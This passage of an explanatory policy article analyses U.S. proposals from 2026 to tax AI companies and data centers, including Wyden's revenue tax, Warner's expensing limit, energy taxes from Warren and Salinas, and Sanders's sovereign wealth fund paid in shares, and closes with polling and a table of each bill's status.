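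The arithmetic is right, but Michel's headline depends on an extreme case. Santa Clara has the highest taxes of the 12 places, mostly on property and electricity, and companies can build elsewhere. He also leaves out the corporate tax deduction businesses can usually take for an excise tax. Deducting $6.6 million at 21 percent saves about $1.4 million, so the total in Santa Clara would be about 96 percent instead of 100. The center in his example is established, so Wyden's exemption for older equipment might reduce its tax.

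Michel also assumes that the data center cannot raise its prices. If every operator owed the tax and charged about 3 percent more, their profits would barely change. Their customers, including AI companies and eventually firms like Alder, would bear the tax instead. That would undermine the Wyden staff's claim that the tax would mainly fall on the technology giants.

His point about which data centers the tax would hurt most is harder to answer. A large operator with a 30 percent margin would lose a tenth of its profit, while a smaller competitor with a 10 percent margin would lose three tenths. A center that made a loss would still owe the tax. Wyden's exemption for small operators helps them only if they don't sell to the large ones, which are the customers many of them want most.

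Michel would rather rely on the corporate income tax, since a successful AI investment will eventually produce taxable profits. Ramzanali has reason to be less patient, and cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favors higher corporate taxes. According to ITEP, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4 percent and Amazon's was 1.4 percent, against a legal rate of 21 percent. Part of that gap should close once the companies slow their investment and have fewer new servers to deduct, but nobody knows when that will happen.

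### Warner's limit on expensing

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a less direct measure, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate on July 21. It would require companies to spread the deduction for AI data center equipment over several years, as they did before the law let them deduct the full cost in the year of purchase.

For a $100,000 server, the first-year deduction would fall from $100,000 to about $20,000. The company would owe $16,800 more tax that year and get all of it back over the next five years. If the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the delay would cost it about $3,100, so the bill works much like a 3 percent tax on buying the server. Alder's share of the servers would have a one-time added cost of about $9,400.

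The government would mostly collect the same money earlier. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, including $6.9 billion in the first year. The bill would lose money from 2034 because companies would by then be taking the deductions they had postponed. The revenue could therefore help pay for a temporary program but not a permanent one.

The bill defines an AI data center as one that has at least one graphics processor and devotes at least 20 percent of its use to developing or running AI. It does not specify how to measure that use, so a company could get three different answers by counting floor space, electricity or computing time. A center at 19 percent could immediately deduct everything it bought, while one at 20 percent would lose that right even for servers it uses for other purposes, such as storing photos.

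An exemption for green buildings could matter more. A center with a Gold or Platinum certificate from LEED, a rating system for environmental design, would keep the full deduction. Keeping it would be worth nearly $800 million for a one-gigawatt data center with $25 billion of servers. Most developers would probably redesign a building for that much money. Lautz and colleagues assume in their main estimate that only 10 percent of affected centers would be certified. In their lowest estimate, they assume 25 percent and put the revenue at $17.5 billion. If most large new centers qualified, the bill would make buildings greener but raise very little money.

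Warner's bill would also require operators of data centers that use 25 megawatts or more to report their water and electricity use, including power they generate themselves. An operator that knowingly failed to report could owe up to $100,000 a day. The reports would make an electricity tax easier to enforce, because a company could no longer hide its use by building its own power plant.

### Taxes on data center energy

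In May 2026, Elizabeth Warren proposed a "reasonable excise tax" on the energy that data centers use, without naming a rate. Her plan also includes a wealth tax and higher taxes on corporations and capital gains. She wrote that larger data centers should pay more. A flat charge per kilowatt-hour would already do that. If she meant a higher rate per kilowatt-hour for larger centers, companies could respond by building several smaller ones.

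In August, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $88 million.

Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste cleanup, according to Leddy. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that would require taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, about what American data centers used in 2023. The estimate seems to leave out the many centers that companies have opened since, so the tax would probably raise more.

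Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, has already adopted a surtax on their electricity to recover some of the costs they impose on others. It kept its tax exemptions for data center equipment, including replacements. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes this as a possible model for other states. The approach follows standard economic advice fairly closely, since it leaves investment alone and taxes a proxy for harm to neighbors. Warner's bill would do the reverse there.

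Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supports Wyden's tax and wants to add one on energy. It suggests adjusting the energy tax when a data center's owner lowers household electricity rates by at least 1 percent. This suits people who are angry about their electricity bills. A tax on electricity helps workers who lose their jobs only if the government spends the money on them, and Salinas's bill would spend most of it on other things.

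### Sanders's tax in shares

On June 18, Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate, turning the plan he had announced earlier that month into a bill. An AI company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half of the company. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another 1 billion. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

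The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI chips, AI models or advanced robots, so Nvidia would have to hand over half its shares. Whenever a company later issued shares, for example to pay its staff, it would have to give the government an equal number. News reports often describe the bill more narrowly, as a one-time tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

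The bill uses compute only as a threshold. It covers an AI model if its developer used at least 10^25 operations to train it, and a company that used a hundred times that amount would owe half of its shares, the same as one that barely reached it. The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year as training methods improved. The bill counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to a different kind of arithmetic.

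Each year the fund could spend 5 percent of its value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. If it owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $25 billion, or about $74 for each person in the country. The fund might have trouble finding the cash, because the bill bars payments that would require it to sell its shares, and a company that makes no profit is unlikely to pay dividends.

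The government would also gain much control over the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, so investors could reasonably expect lower returns. Someone who fears that AI companies will become too powerful to tax might still value this control more than the $74.

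### Funds and candidates

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" in 2025, with money from the industry. He did not settle on a tax but suggested taxing profits or revenue, according to the Tax Foundation's *AI Tax Policy*. The choice would matter because a tax on profits would currently collect nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was planning an excise tax on AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, income support and health coverage, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*, citing Axios. A second measure would automatically trigger a government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters. That trigger is slower than Casar's but less likely to be set off by one bad month.

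Candidates supported token taxes too. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported that progressives were floating token and energy taxes before the midterm elections. Tom Steyer, running for governor of California, wanted to charge a fraction of a cent per unit of data, and Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, also backed a token tax.

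### What happened to the compute tax?

Ramzanali's list of 34 ways to tax AI, published in October, divides the idea of a compute tax among several entries, none of which has that name: a tax on data centers' gross receipts, a tax on cloud computing, a tax on computer equipment, a tariff or export fee on chips, and a token tax. Wyden's proposal fits the tax on gross receipts, and Casar's combines the token tax with a tax on AI revenue, which the list treats separately. Warner's bill belongs under the loss of federal tax preferences, and Sanders's under public ownership.

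Lawmakers avoided taxing computing itself partly because companies already keep records of sales, electricity use and depreciation, whereas a tax per operation would require a new kind of measurement. Wyden's tax shows that a government can tax most of the same activity through its price.

Lawmakers also wanted to solve different problems. Warren and Salinas were responding partly to anger about data centers, and an electricity tax fits that complaint. Casar wanted AI companies to pay for jobs, so he proposed taxing what they sell. Sanders wanted the public to own part of the industry. In an August article for the Tax Policy Center, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon complained that people had jumped to "which tax?" before settling what the tax was for. That criticism is fair to the debate as a whole, but most of the sponsors seem to have a clear purpose.

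### Public opinion and Republican views

Polls show majority support for taxing AI, although groups with a stake in the results paid for some of them. Ramzanali cites an October survey for a group called Project 270, in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June poll by Justice Research Group for Working Families Power, a progressive organization, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to help workers.

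The June question described a tax on companies like Alder. Casar's bill would tax such a company directly only if it ran an open-weight model to reduce its workforce costs. Otherwise, his tax and Wyden's would treat the AI Alder uses the same as the AI Birch uses, even though Birch kept its staff. The poll result is therefore weak evidence of support for either plan. The same poll found more support for large-scale retraining and apprenticeships than for the tax, with 85 percent in favor, according to Common Dreams.

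Republicans in Congress have mainly addressed AI's effect on jobs without proposing taxes. Senators Jim Banks of Indiana and Jon Husted of Ohio joined two Democrats on a bill to track layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor and to study rapid retraining. Representative Mike Lawler of New York and a Democratic colleague proposed a tax credit for companies that train their workers to use AI. The credit would cover 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year.

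The tracking bill could still matter to supporters of a tax on companies that displace workers, because it would begin to record which layoffs involved AI. But a company that knew a tax might follow would have a reason to attribute its layoffs to something else.

There is more agreement about tax breaks. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute expects companies to build data centers without subsidies and told readers that the obvious place to start was "nixing all the subsidies," as Leddy reports. Wyden's staff also consider special incentives unnecessary. But Wyden and Warner treat expensing as a subsidy when data centers use it, while the Tax Foundation regards it as the right way to tax any investment.

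### Where the bills stand

| Sponsor | What the proposal would tax | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Shares of AI, chip and robotics companies | 50% of the company, paid in new shares | Introduced June 18; in the Senate Finance Committee |
| Warner | AI data center equipment, through slower deductions | No separate rate | Introduced July 21 |
| Casar | Token value or AI sales, whichever gives the higher tax | 2% or 3% at first | Introduced August 6; in two House committees |
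| Salinas | Data center electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Introduced in August |
| Wyden | Data center revenue | "Low single-digit" in the August plan | Draft released October 23 |
| Warren | Data center energy | Not specified | Proposed in an article in May |
| Kelly | Possibly AI profits or revenue | Not specified | Policy proposal |

Casar's bill gained one more Democratic sponsor, Ro Khanna of California, two weeks after its introduction. Because it would create a jobs agency, it has to pass through the committee on education and the workforce as well as the tax committee. Republicans control both committees and the Senate Finance Committee until the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.
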